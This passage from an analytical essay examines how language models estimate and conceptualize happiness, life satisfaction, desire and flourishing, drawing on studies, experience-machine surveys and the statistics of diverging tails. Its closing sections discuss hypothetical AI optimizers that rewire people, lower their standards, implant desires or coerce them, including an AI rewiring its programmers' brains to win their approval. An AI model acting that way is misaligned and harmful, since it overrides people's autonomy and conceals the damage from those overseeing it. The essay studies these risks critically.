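Rearranging gives happiness = satisfaction − *a* × rurality. Among counties with equal satisfaction, the more rural ones are then less happy simply because the regression holds satisfaction fixed. The paper's finding about the pandemic has the same weakness, because each estimate holds the other measure fixed. Relative to 2014, a positive happiness average was 4 points less likely in 2022, and a positive satisfaction average was 12 points more likely. The unadjusted rural and urban averages don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the labels differ.

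They still don't establish that each label measures what its name suggests. Rural users may write more about home and church, and the model may have learned to associate those topics with satisfaction. What people are willing to post also varies by place. Iacus and colleagues found that Twitter posts from rural counties express depression less often, although people there report more frequent mental distress in health surveys. So the posts alone don't show that rural Americans are more satisfied with their lives.

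The happiness and life satisfaction labels are close to redundant in counties with plentiful data. Happiness, rurality and voting together account for 92.5 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction (a correlation of about 0.96) in a regression that gives more weight to counties with more precise estimates. Nearly all of this is due to happiness. The yearly correlations are much lower, but they count every county equally, so some of the apparent independence is probably noise from counties with few posts.

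International data suggest the same conclusion. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) compares labels from the same project with World Values Survey answers in 30 countries. It uses factor analysis, which looks for an unobserved quantity, called a factor, that would explain why several measures rise and fall together. A measure's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the factor is the only link between two measures, their correlation is the product of their loadings. The last row of this table gives that product.

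| | Model's labels for posts | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Loading of happiness | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Loading of life satisfaction | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Implied correlation between them | 0.94 | 0.65 |

Iacus and colleagues describe the high loadings as a sign that the labels are coherent, but they are also evidence against the model keeping satisfaction apart from feeling. Across countries, the model's two ratings are nearly interchangeable, unlike people's answers to the two survey questions. The label for depression has a loading of −0.997 on the same factor, which suggests that the factor measures little more than how cheerful a country's posts are. The factor also corresponds only weakly to the survey factor (0.25, 95 per cent interval −0.08 to 0.58).

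Part of the contrast may come from the method. Survey respondents answer two separate questions, but the model produces both ratings in one pass over a short post, so the post's general tone can easily influence both. The loadings are also uncertain because there are only 30 countries. Still, the results suggest that the model can separate satisfaction from mood when a writer mentions both, but estimates one from the other when the writer doesn't, which is the case for most posts.

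### Satisfaction and autonomy in people's own words

Estimating a construct from text is easier for a model when people write about that construct. *Language-based assessments can predict psychological and subjective well-being* reports three studies in which participants described their satisfaction with life and their autonomy, in speech or writing, and filled in standard questionnaires on both. The researchers then tested how well language models could predict the questionnaire scores from the descriptions.

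Satisfaction was consistently easier to predict than autonomy. GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.75 with people's satisfaction scores and at 0.49 with their autonomy scores. Squaring these correlations shows that the estimates account for about 56 per cent of the variation in satisfaction and 24 per cent in autonomy. GPT-3.5 was nearly as good on satisfaction (0.71). Predictions built on BERT, an older and smaller model, did worse, and the correlations for language-based predictions across both constructs ranged from 0.16 to 0.63.

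A noisier questionnaire could explain some of the gap. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of variation in its scores that isn't random error, and even a perfect estimate of someone's autonomy can't correlate with those scores at more than the square root of the reliability. With a poor reliability of 0.6, the highest possible correlation would be √0.6, or about 0.77. That is still far above 0.49, so noise in the questionnaire is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

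Another explanation is that people express satisfaction more uniformly than autonomy. In these studies, descriptions of satisfaction centered on positive emotion and social life, while descriptions of autonomy varied more from person to person. The researchers conclude that language-based tools are better suited to measuring hedonic well-being than abstract constructs such as autonomy, which many psychologists consider part of flourishing.

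But this common grouping puts life satisfaction with feeling on the hedonic side, which obscures the difference between them that matters here. If satisfied people mostly write in positive emotional language, a model could estimate their satisfaction fairly accurately from mood alone. Its errors would be concentrated among people like the satisfied but gloomy John, who are too rare in most samples to lower the correlation much. So the reason text predicts satisfaction better than autonomy may be that it predicts mood best of all.

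### Estimating satisfaction from a profile

The largest study of this kind, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), gave the models short profiles based on survey answers, with no text written by the person. The profiles described 64,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, 1,000 from each of 64 countries, and covered such things as age, education, employment, health and country. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B then estimated how satisfied each person was with their life, from 0 to 10. The study later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025).

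GPT's and Llama's estimates were each off from people's answers by 1.57 points on average, and those of Gemma, the least accurate, by 1.80. An ordinary linear regression was off by 1.37. The survey answers had a standard deviation of 2.28. If they were normally distributed, guessing the average for everyone would be off by about 1.8 points (2.28 × √(2 ÷ π)). They aren't, so this baseline is rough, but it suggests that the models' estimates contain limited information about individuals.

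The comparison favours the regression, which was trained on the real answers of 80 per cent of the respondents, while the language models had access to none. The survey's scale starts at 1, not 0. Some of Gemma's error arose because its estimates were too low on average, at 6.0 compared with 7.0 for people's answers. All four models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

To see how the models weighted the information in the profiles, Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran the same regression on people's real answers and on each model's estimates, and compared the coefficients.

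| Feature of the person | Weight in the models' estimates, compared with real answers |
|---|---|
| Perceived freedom | Too small in all four |
| Income | Too small in all four |
| Education | Too large in three of four (not Claude) |
| Considering democracy important | Too large |
| Unemployment | Penalty too large |
| Poor health | Penalty too large |

Among people with similar incomes, jobs and family situations, more education goes with little or no extra satisfaction. But GPT, Llama and Gemma predicted that satisfaction would rise steadily with education. They also underestimated how much feeling in control of their lives matters to people.

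The models also understated the differences between countries, even though every profile named the person's country. After adjustment for individual characteristics, average satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 point above it, while the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the American level. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians reported unusually high satisfaction given their circumstances, but the models did not raise their estimates for people from these countries and sometimes lowered them. Ethiopians, Iraqis and Zimbabweans reported the lowest satisfaction, but the models placed them only modestly below average.

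With individual characteristics held fixed, GPT, Llama and Claude were all least accurate in Ethiopia. GPT and Llama were most accurate in the Netherlands, and Claude was most accurate in Malaysia. Gemma was most accurate in Iraq and least accurate in Mexico. It generally underestimated satisfaction, so it would come closest where people really are dissatisfied.

### A stereotype of a good life, or missing facts

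One interpretation is that the models substitute a stereotype of a good life for people's own judgments of their lives. Many writers admire the life of an educated, healthy, employed person who values democracy, and an outside observer might rate that life highly, though the person living it might not. If this interpretation is right, the models' estimates partly reflect an outsider's standards, as the flourishing reading does, even when the task names life satisfaction.

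Uneven training data would be a simpler explanation. Rich countries with widespread internet access produce most of the text that models learn from, and what makes people satisfied may differ between those countries and others. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that the part of the models' error predictable from individual characteristics was larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet use. For example, satisfaction rises much more steeply with income in less developed countries than in developed ones, but all four models predicted almost the same slope for both.

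A model could make all of these mistakes with a sound concept of life satisfaction. Someone who understands the question but has read little about Ethiopia will also misjudge how Ethiopians answer it. The overweighting of education could be a statistical error. Educated people tend to earn more, so a model that has learned that they are more satisfied may raise its estimate once for their education and again for their income. The underweighting of freedom is also ambiguous, because perceived freedom and satisfaction are both self-ratings, and people who rate everything about themselves highly may make freedom look more important in the survey than it is.

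A further experiment supports the missing-facts explanation. When the researchers told Claude that people in Sub-Saharan Africa tend to report lower life satisfaction than people in many other regions, its estimates for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe fell toward the real values but didn't reach them. One sentence of information probably wouldn't repair a mistaken concept. But the sentence also changed Claude's estimates for Latin American countries, which it didn't mention, so Claude wasn't simply filling in one missing fact.

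Pataranutaporn and colleagues propose a source of error besides the training data, which is that models treat similar wording as similar meaning. To test this, they gave the models fake research papers about absurd habits. In one set, people who wore clothes made of moondust were more satisfied, and people who ate food that changes colour were less satisfied. The models then estimated satisfaction for people with these habits and with five habits whose wording lay between the two, such as wearing garments that shift with emotions. Estimates from GPT, Gemma and Llama changed gradually along the series, and reversing the fake findings reversed the pattern. Claude's estimates barely changed.

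The researchers take this as evidence that the models rely on surface similarity and lack conceptual understanding. That conclusion is too strong, because the invented habits have no correct answer. Someone who believed that moondust clothing makes people satisfied might reasonably expect the same of stardust clothing. The researchers' underlying worry is still relevant, because "happiness" and "life satisfaction" are close in language but different in psychology, so a model might treat questions about them as interchangeable. People also do this. For example, the headline question in MIT Media Lab's *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, a summary of the study for general readers, is "Can AI Predict Human Happiness?", although the models estimated only life satisfaction.

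The World Values Survey also asks people how happy they are, so an experimenter could test the model directly by having it estimate both answers from each of the same profiles, in separate conversations. If the model's two estimates correlated much more strongly than people's two answers do, it would be merging satisfaction and happiness even when the task names each one. Some of the extra correlation would be expected, because estimates from a profile lack the random variation in real answers. A regression for each question, fitted to the survey data, would show how closely two good estimates from the same profile should agree.

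The survey lets respondents decide what "happy" means, so a third question, about how the person felt yesterday, would separate mood from life satisfaction more cleanly. Unemployed people would be especially informative. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a study of them called "Dissatisfied with life but having a good day", and a model that distinguishes satisfaction from mood should predict that losing a job lowers satisfaction more than it lowers daily mood. The experimenter could also add the person's own judgment to the profile, for example that she considers her life a failure. If her university degree still raised the model's estimate of her satisfaction, missing facts about her country would be unlikely to explain it.

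## What models say people would choose, and what they call a good life

A person's writing often shows their mood and how satisfied they are with life. The desire and flourishing readings of happiness depend instead on what people want and which lives are worth having. If people meant "getting what I want" by "happiness", they would always expect to be happier with whatever they chose. They usually do, but the exceptions follow a pattern.

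### Choosing the less happy option

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, gave hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One choice was between a job that pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep, and a job that pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows about 6 hours of sleep. Most participants said which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

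The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average. The table shows how often the two answers disagreed among the Cornell students, excluding those who expected no difference in happiness.

| First option / second option | Happier with the first, chose the second | Happier with the second, chose the first |
|---|---|---|
| Apple / orange | 3% | 2% |
| Concert / friend's birthday dinner | 15% | 7% |
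| Fame after death / higher pay | 17% | 8% |
| Sociable college / more selective but isolated college | 22% | 3% |
| More sleep / more money | 23% | 1% |
| Interesting internship / boring one that helps one's career | 35% | 3% |

Many students gave up some expected happiness for a career, a better college or more money. If these disagreements were just slips, they would be about equally common in both directions, as they are for the fruit. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Only 7 per cent of the students said any such disagreement in their answers was a mistake.

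Asking someone both questions may encourage them to look for a contrast. When Benjamin and colleagues put the two questions to different people, the average gap between choices and predictions shrank from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. Asking the same person both questions therefore seems to exaggerate the gap, but it doesn't explain all of it.

The Cornell students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. Among students who expected the same happiness, the aspects that best predicted their choices were sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor. It explained 38 per cent of the variation in choices by itself, and adding the other aspects raised this only to 41 per cent. They mattered more for the internships, where they raised the figure from 24 to 37 per cent.

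Many people wanted something that they didn't expect to make them happier, which counts against the desire reading as an account of how people use "happier". These results also suggest that people want some of the things on philosophers' lists of what makes a life flourish, such as purpose and autonomy, without fully counting them as part of their own happiness. In Denver, choices conflicted with predictions of happiness in 17 per cent of cases and with predictions of life satisfaction in 11 per cent, so "satisfied" is somewhat closer than "happy" to what people would choose.

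### Choosing between whole lives

A language model trained on novels, obituaries and complaints about work could learn what people want, even without survey data. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested this with pairs of life stories. Each story describes a whole life in three to five paragraphs, including the person's work, family, friendships, hobbies, income and death. Participants read two stories and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

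A research assistant wrote 28 basic stories before language models were widely available. The researchers then randomly varied five details. The main character died at any age from 60 to 90 and earned between two thirds and four thirds of a typical income for their occupation. The year of death ranged from 2000 to 2019, which also changed the year of birth. Some stories included a sentence about hardship at work, such as stress or a career setback, and some included one about good health.

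Of 3,746 Americans who completed the first survey, 3,050 passed checks for rushed answers and AI use. Each of them chose one option from each of six pairs, and 2,162 made six more valid choices in a second survey. The researchers gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. In one version it had to answer immediately with a single letter ("direct choice"), and in the other it could reason first ("reasoned choice").

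Two people who read the same pair of lives chose the same one 61 per cent of the time, which is a correlation of 0.22. (When choices are split about evenly, the correlation is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement.) GPT-5.4 agreed with a random person about 66 per cent of the time when it answered directly, a correlation of 0.33, and about 68 per cent when it reasoned first, a correlation of 0.36. Its choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's did.

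### How the 86 and 92 per cent figures arise

GPT-5.4 could beat another person at this task just by being more consistent. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice only 74 per cent of the time. To allow for this, Abdel Haq and colleagues assumed that people and the model both give a considered answer some of the time and otherwise pick at random. From repeated choices, they estimated that people give considered answers about 70 per cent of the time, and that GPT-5.4 does so about 91 per cent of the time when it answers directly.

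People also disagree about which life is better. After removing the random answers, the researchers estimated that on average about 80 per cent of people prefer one life in a pair and 20 per cent the other, a lead of 0.59 before rounding. If GPT-5.4's considered answers always matched the majority, its correlation with people's choices would be

0.70 × 0.91 × 0.59 ≈ 0.38

The actual correlation was 0.326, about 86 per cent of this maximum. The same calculation for reasoned choice gives 92 per cent. These percentages are the published estimates of how often GPT-5.4 correctly inferred the majority's preference. Because they equal the ratio of the two correlations, they seem to be based on counting the model's other answers as uninformative rather than as choices of the life the minority preferred. Some of those answers would match the majority by luck, so the model would agree with the majority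 a little more often than these estimates.

Both estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a perfect score but also with one below 70 per cent.

Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because the human results were unpublished when the researchers tested GPT-5.4. Giving the model information about a respondent's age, family and attitudes to work and money did not meaningfully improve its predictions. It seems to have learned what Americans typically prefer, but not how preferences vary from person to person.

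### How much income a longer life is worth

A model might do well at this task by picking whichever story sounds more pleasant. Trade-offs are a harder test because the model must weigh one good thing against another. The researchers estimated how strongly each detail affected choices, then divided by the effect of income. For example, longevity affected GPT-5.4's direct choices 1.84 times as strongly as it affected people's, and income affected the model's choices 1.27 times as strongly. The model therefore valued longevity relative to income about 1.45 times as much as people did (1.84 ÷ 1.27).

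| Detail, valued in income | Direct choice, compared with people | Reasoned choice, compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Longevity | 45% higher | 127% higher |
| Hardship at work | 31% lower | 75% higher |

Only the direct choices give values within 50 per cent of the human ones. The differences aren't statistically significant, but an estimate that is off by 45 per cent isn't a close match. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices slightly better but valued these details less accurately, and the difference was significant for longevity. The human estimates for good health and year of birth were too imprecise for a useful comparison.

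Abdel Haq and colleagues also estimated how much people and GPT-5.4 valued everything else in each of the 28 basic stories, including relationships, careers and community involvement. The model's direct choices accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in people's valuations, and its reasoned choices for 58 per cent. The stories contain many of the goods that matter on the flourishing reading, but 28 stories are too few to show how much a single good, such as friendship, contributes.

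The order of the stories also affected GPT-5.4's direct choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. The researchers adjusted their estimates for order.

### Preferring a life and calling it happier

The question in this experiment doesn't mention happiness. GPT-5.4 might use "happy" only for people who feel good, or it might use "happier life" to mean whichever life people would choose. Either way, it would give the same answers if it had learned that Americans will accept some hardship for a longer life. The experiment is therefore evidence of what the model has learned about preferences, but not of how it uses "happy".

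It also differs from the desire reading, which depends on whether the person in the story got what *that person* wanted. A reader might prefer the life of a wealthy lawyer even though the lawyer didn't want it and had always longed to be a painter.

A simple extension would be to give the same model the same pairs and ask, "Which of these two people had the happier life?" The experimenter would ask each question in a separate conversation, in both story orders, and compare the answers to the two questions. Some would differ by chance, because the model doesn't always answer the same question the same way. GPT-5.4's direct choices had a correlation of 0.83 with its own repeated choices, so its answers differ about (1 − 0.83) ÷ 2, or 8 to 9 per cent, of the time. If answers to the two questions differed much more often than this, it would show that the model distinguishes the happier life from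 the preferred one.

The direction of the disagreements would be more informative than their number. If the model uses "happier" as people do, the findings of Benjamin and colleagues suggest that income should affect its judgments of which life is happier less than its judgments of which life people would choose. The answers to the two questions could also differ when one life is longer. Suppose two people are equally cheerful and satisfied throughout their lives, but one dies at 62 and the other at 88. Most readers would presumably choose the longer life. The longer life is also happier if happiness is a total, as in Bentham's definition, but not if "happier" describes what the person's life was typically like.

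Matching answers to the two questions would be weaker evidence, because people often choose a life they expect to be happier, and a model with a pure pleasure concept might predict this. A direct test of the desire reading would also need stories that vary what the main character most wanted, as the stories about Ruth do. The experimenter could then ask about each reading separately and see which answer best predicts the model's answer about happiness.

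### Why people refuse the experience machine

The experience machine offers a similar but more extreme choice, in which a person gains pleasant experiences but loses contact with reality. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) reports that only 16 per cent of 79 people given Nozick's original story would plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused rejected part of the story; for example, some worried that the machine would break down. Others mentioned responsibilities to other people, which are reasons to stay out even if life in the machine would be better for oneself.

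Many people may also simply prefer to keep the life they have. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice by telling students that they were already in a machine and could leave. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, the share who chose reality depended on what they had been told about it:

| Life outside the machine | Chose reality |
|---|---|
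| No details | 54% |
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13 per cent as the overall result, but that figure is only for the prison version. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports that each version had just 24 participants, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) still argues that status quo preference and risk aversion may influence such choices.

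Weijers tried to remove the influence of the status quo by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. About 55 per cent of 82 people said the machine would be best for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that people might value reality and still recommend a machine that is much more enjoyable. In Rowland's version, Boris will be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 participants said he should choose reality.

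That result has a weakness, because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Even someone almost certain that only pleasure matters might pick reality in case it matters too, without giving up any pleasure. But in their written explanations, only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

People may value reality partly for the other people in it. In a newer survey by Weijers, 42 per cent of 140 Americans said that accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for themselves. A separate group of 101 were given a version of the story in which all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68 per cent of them said the same.

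Rowland's version is the most useful for interpreting "happy". The story states that Boris will be as happy in the machine as outside it, and nearly everyone still recommends reality. They didn't have to judge whether he would be happy, so their answers aren't direct evidence of how they use the word. But the case shows why refusing the machine doesn't settle what someone means by "happy", since a person can consistently believe that Boris would be happy in the machine and better off outside it.

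### How models answer the same question

An informal comparison from the era of GPT-4o, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, asked five models to answer questions from a survey of professional philosophers as they would if they had opinions. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 all answered that they would not enter the experience machine. Claude's answer cited the value of authentic experiences and genuine relationships, and Gemini's described real experiences, even negative ones, as seemingly essential for a meaningful life.

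These answers suggest that the models' stated view of what is worth having is not purely hedonistic. They fit both the desire and the flourishing readings, since a person might refuse the machine because they want real friends or because real friends are good for them whatever they want. The same models' answers about the meaning of life lean toward personal choice. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all called it subjective, and GPT-4o's answer was that people construct it from their experiences, relationships and values. This is hard to reconcile with an objective list of goods, although a meaningful life may differ from a life that is good for the person living it.

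The comparison can't show how stable these views are, because it reports one short answer per model to each question and all five models are now old. The models may also have refused the experience machine because they had learned the standard answer. Weijers found 28 scholars who had written that the machine refutes hedonism or similar theories, and ethics textbooks have often repeated the argument. A model that had learned this answer would refuse the machine even if contact with reality made no difference to its other judgements.

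The different versions of the story offer a way to check. A model that just repeats the textbook answer would probably recommend reality in all of them, while one that predicts people's answers should recommend the machine more often when Boris enjoys it much more or when the alternative is prison. Questions about Boris are also clearer than questions about the model itself. GPT-4o answered that a simulated reality "would deprive me of genuine experiences and personal growth", which fits a human life better than a chatbot's situation.

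The experimenter should then ask whether Boris in the machine is happy, whether he would be better off in reality, and whether he is leading a good life. A model that answers that he is happy, but would be better off in reality and is not leading a good life, would have a psychological concept of happiness and a more demanding view of well-being and the good life. Kneer and Haybron found a similar pattern in people, who applied a much stricter standard to "leads a good life" than to "happy". If the model instead answered that Boris feels wonderful and is satisfied with his life but is not happy, that would be evidence for the desire or flourishing reading of "happy".

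All five models in the informal comparison were assistants, so we can't tell from their answers whether the refusals came from pretraining or post-training. During post-training, developers may have discouraged answers that recommend escaping into a simulation. Giving the stories about Boris to a base model would help to separate the effects of the two stages. If the base model differed from the assistants only on whether he should enter the machine, that would suggest post-training changed the advice a model gives but not whom it calls happy.

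## What happens when one reading is maximized

Two people can use "happy" in slightly different senses for years without noticing, because they mostly apply it to ordinary lives, where the readings tend to agree. But a system that optimizes for happiness compares many options and picks the one with the highest score, and correlated measures differ most at such extremes. It may also find options unlike anything in past experience, where the measures may not be correlated at all.

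### The best of a thousand options

Suppose a system ranks its options by how much pleasure they produce, but the people affected care about life satisfaction. Let X be an option's pleasure and Y its satisfaction, each in standard deviations from the average option. If the two are jointly normal (so that a scatter plot of them forms an oval cloud) with correlation r, then

Y = r·X + √(1 − r²)·Z

where Z is everything that affects satisfaction but has nothing to do with pleasure. Z also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Picking an option for its pleasure gives no information about Z, so Z is still 0 on average. An option with pleasure x therefore has an expected satisfaction of r·x.

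There is no simple exact formula for how high the best of n options scores on average. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation:

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

If pleasure and satisfaction scores are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest pleasure score among 1,000 options is about 3.24 on average. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two, the option with the most pleasure has an expected satisfaction of about 1.62. Choosing the option with the most satisfaction would have given about 3.24 on that measure, so people who care about satisfaction get, on average, half of what was available.

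| Number of options | Score on the chosen measure | Other measure, r = 0.5 | Other measure, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.43 | 3.41 |

The shortfall is (1 − r)·x, so it grows as the search gets larger. Replication Index estimates a correlation of 0.7 between mood and life satisfaction across people, but the correlation across a system's options could be quite different.

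This problem is easy to miss in everyday comparisons. If someone picks two options at random, the two measures agree on which is better with probability ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π, where r is the correlation between the measures. That is 67 per cent for r = 0.5 and 75 per cent for r = 0.7. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that the chance of the same option ranking first on both measures falls towards 1/n as the number of options, n, grows. With 193 options, the correlation has to be about 0.92 for this chance to reach 50 per cent.

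However, an option that isn't the best can still be very good. A satisfaction score of 1.62 is better than about 95 per cent of the options, and the option with the most pleasure has only about a 3 per cent chance of being below average on satisfaction. If the readings were always jointly normal and positively correlated, maximizing the wrong one would be wasteful but usually not harmful.

### Two essays on diverging tails, and the replies

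Lewis (2014) made this statistical point well known among people who write about AI in *Why the tails come apart*. Lewis imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent. Ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, and they will probably be about average in conscientiousness. Around 500 people are 3 standard deviations above average, and with that many, some will also be 2 above average in conscientiousness. Those few will be richer than the ten, so the richest person probably isn't the most intelligent. (Lewis also writes that an R-squared of 0.5 turns +4 on one measure into an expected +2 on the other. That is true of a correlation of 0.5. An R-squared of 0.5 means a correlation of about 0.71, which gives +2.8.)

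Several readers pointed out that the result depends on the distribution. One simulated a cause that occasionally takes enormous values and found that the case with the most extreme cause usually had the most extreme outcome. Lewis replied that the cause in that simulation varied so much that it swamped everything else. Another reader gave the example of financial markets, where sectors that are largely uncorrelated in ordinary times fall together in a crash. Two variables can therefore still agree at their extremes, and whether they do for happiness depends on what produces the extremes.

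Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) applies the idea to happiness and then to morality. Scandinavian countries rank first in surveys that ask people to rate their lives, Latin American countries in surveys about positive emotion, and African countries in surveys about meaning. Alexander imagines a child who learns the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These cases don't settle whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier, yet the child will have an opinion. Two people who learned the word this way might agree on 99.9 per cent of questions and never discover that their concepts differ.

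A reader suggested using principal component analysis to find the common factor. Another replied that this can't show whether feeling or satisfaction matters more to happiness.

*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* disputes the premise that these properties are positively correlated. It argues that the most meaningful life is a constant struggle against adversity, so each gain in meaning requires an equal loss of positive emotion, and not only at the extremes. Applied to people in general, this claim conflicts with the positive correlation that Margolis and colleagues found between pleasure and flourishing. It is more plausible for the best available lives, because someone who already has health, friends and enough money may well have to give up some comfort to achieve more. One of Lewis's readers described the statistical version, known as Berkson's paradox.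 Two positively correlated measures can become negatively correlated among cases selected for a high total, and an optimizer chooses from cases selected in this way.

### When the usual causes no longer link the readings

Alexander doubts that diverging tails are the right comparison for morality. People with the strongest grip still have strong arms, but a universe converted into euphoric nervous tissue would be abominable from a religious point of view, rather than merely second best. He instead compares the situation to the San Francisco Bay Area's train lines, which share track for many stops and then split toward opposite ends of the map, so passengers don't need to know which line they are on unless they travel past the split.

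Up to a point, the four kinds of happiness increase together, because the same causes, such as a new friendship, usually produce all four. A system that can produce one kind directly doesn't need those causes.

Suppose each person has 10 units of resources. A unit spent on ordinary things, such as friends, health and work, adds one point of pleasure and one of satisfaction. Until now people have spent between 0 and 10 units this way and had no other option, so in past data pleasure and satisfaction correlate perfectly. Then someone invents a brain stimulator that adds 5 points of pleasure per unit and no satisfaction. With u units spent on ordinary things and s on stimulation,

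pleasure = u + 5s

satisfaction = u

A system that maximizes pleasure spends all 10 units on stimulation. Pleasure rises to 50, and satisfaction falls to 0, the lowest level in the data. The formula r·x would have predicted no loss, since r was 1. A high correlation in past data therefore supports predictions only about options that work through the same causes. This limit matters for a model that learned its concept of happiness from text, where the readings rarely diverge.

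### Maximizing pleasure

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, collects the best-known scenarios to criticize them. In one, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a superintelligent system finds it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a world that suits them as they are. In another, the system fills the universe with trillions of digital minds that repeat a single pleasant experience. If the goal is to maximize total pleasure, it doesn't matter whether the minds that feel it are human, or whether anything else happens to them.

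The dopamine drip in Loosemore's title would probably not produce pleasure. According to *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, dopamine is necessary for wanting something but not for liking it. Patients on the drip might crave intensely without enjoying anything, so a pleasure optimizer would have to use another method.

The main objection is that people care about more than how they feel, which is also the reason behind most refusals of the experience machine. Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, asks in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* whether we should care about the things that make us happy apart from the happiness they bring. A hedonist can answer that we shouldn't, and that the jars horrify us because we picture ourselves in them with our present feelings. The experiments on status quo preference give this answer some support. But even if the hedonist is right about what is good for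 people, most people who asked a machine for happiness would not have meant the jars.

### Maximizing satisfaction

Satisfaction depends on people's standards as well as on their lives. As a rough model,

satisfaction = perceived quality of life − standard

Lowering a person's standard by one point raises their satisfaction as much as improving their life by one point, and it could be far easier. A system could hide better lives from people, train them to expect little, or alter their judgement directly. Loosemore quotes a small-scale example from Yudkowsky, in which an AI designed to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do better by rewiring their brains than by improving the code.

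Sen's argument about people in severe deprivation applies here with more force, because the optimizer would be creating the resignation on purpose. Still, lowering one's standards isn't always bad. A perfectionist might seek a therapist's help to do it, and many religious and philosophical traditions recommend wanting less from life. Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed and autonomous explains the difference, because the perfectionist understands and chooses the change, unlike someone whose standards a machine has secretly lowered.

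### Maximizing fulfilled desires

A system that maximizes desire satisfaction can change either the world or people's desires, and changing the desires is usually easier. It could give everyone an intense desire for the sun to rise and remove any desire that is hard to fulfil.

Parfit imagines an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. Every morning the addict wakes with an overwhelming desire for another dose, which is always available. A theory that adds up fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, implies that addiction could make the addict's life much better, which is hard to believe. Parfit suggests counting only global desires, which are about one's life as a whole, and most people would prefer overall not to be addicted. That avoids the problem with the drug, but a system that can implant a craving could presumably also implant a desire to lead a life of cravings.

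Counting only the desires people have now would stop the optimizer from replacing those desires, because most people don't want that. But people's desires also change for good reasons. A system that acted only on what a ten-year-old wants would serve that person badly at thirty. And if a desire can count as satisfied without the person knowing, as in Parfit's case of the stranger, the optimizer might devote a lot of resources to distant outcomes that people once hoped for and will never hear about.

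### Maximizing flourishing

Flourishing is harder to fake by altering someone's mind, because it requires real friends, knowledge and achievements. An optimizer would therefore have a reason to impose these on people. It could assign them to demanding friendships, keep them in school for decades, and prevent them from spending even an afternoon idly. Heathwood's loner Ira, who kept up friendships he neither enjoyed nor wanted, is a mild example of this.

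Putting autonomy on the list, as Griffin does, limits the coercion only if autonomy is weighted heavily enough. If the system adds up scores for the different goods, a large enough gain in knowledge can outweigh the loss of free choice. The scoring can also reward things of little value. Memorizing the number of bricks in every building in town adds many true beliefs, and ten thousand slight acquaintances might outscore three close friends.

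People would probably complain if the machine imposed excellence on them. But those whose pleasure, standards or desires it had altered might report that everything was fine, so asking them afterwards would not reveal the mistake.

### A fixed score, or the whole model's judgement

All these scenarios assume that the system maximizes one measure regardless of the consequences. Whether a system built on a language model would do so depends on which part of the model guides it.

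A fixed score is a measure that someone takes from a model once and then leaves unchanged, such as the reading along Claude's "happy" vector. A different design asks the whole model about each plan, so that everything it has learned can affect the answer. If the plan were to keep people in jars, a vivid description of their bliss would presumably give a high reading on the "happy" vector, which mostly reflects pleasant excitement. But if a developer asked the model whether people who wanted to be happier would want this, it would almost certainly answer no.

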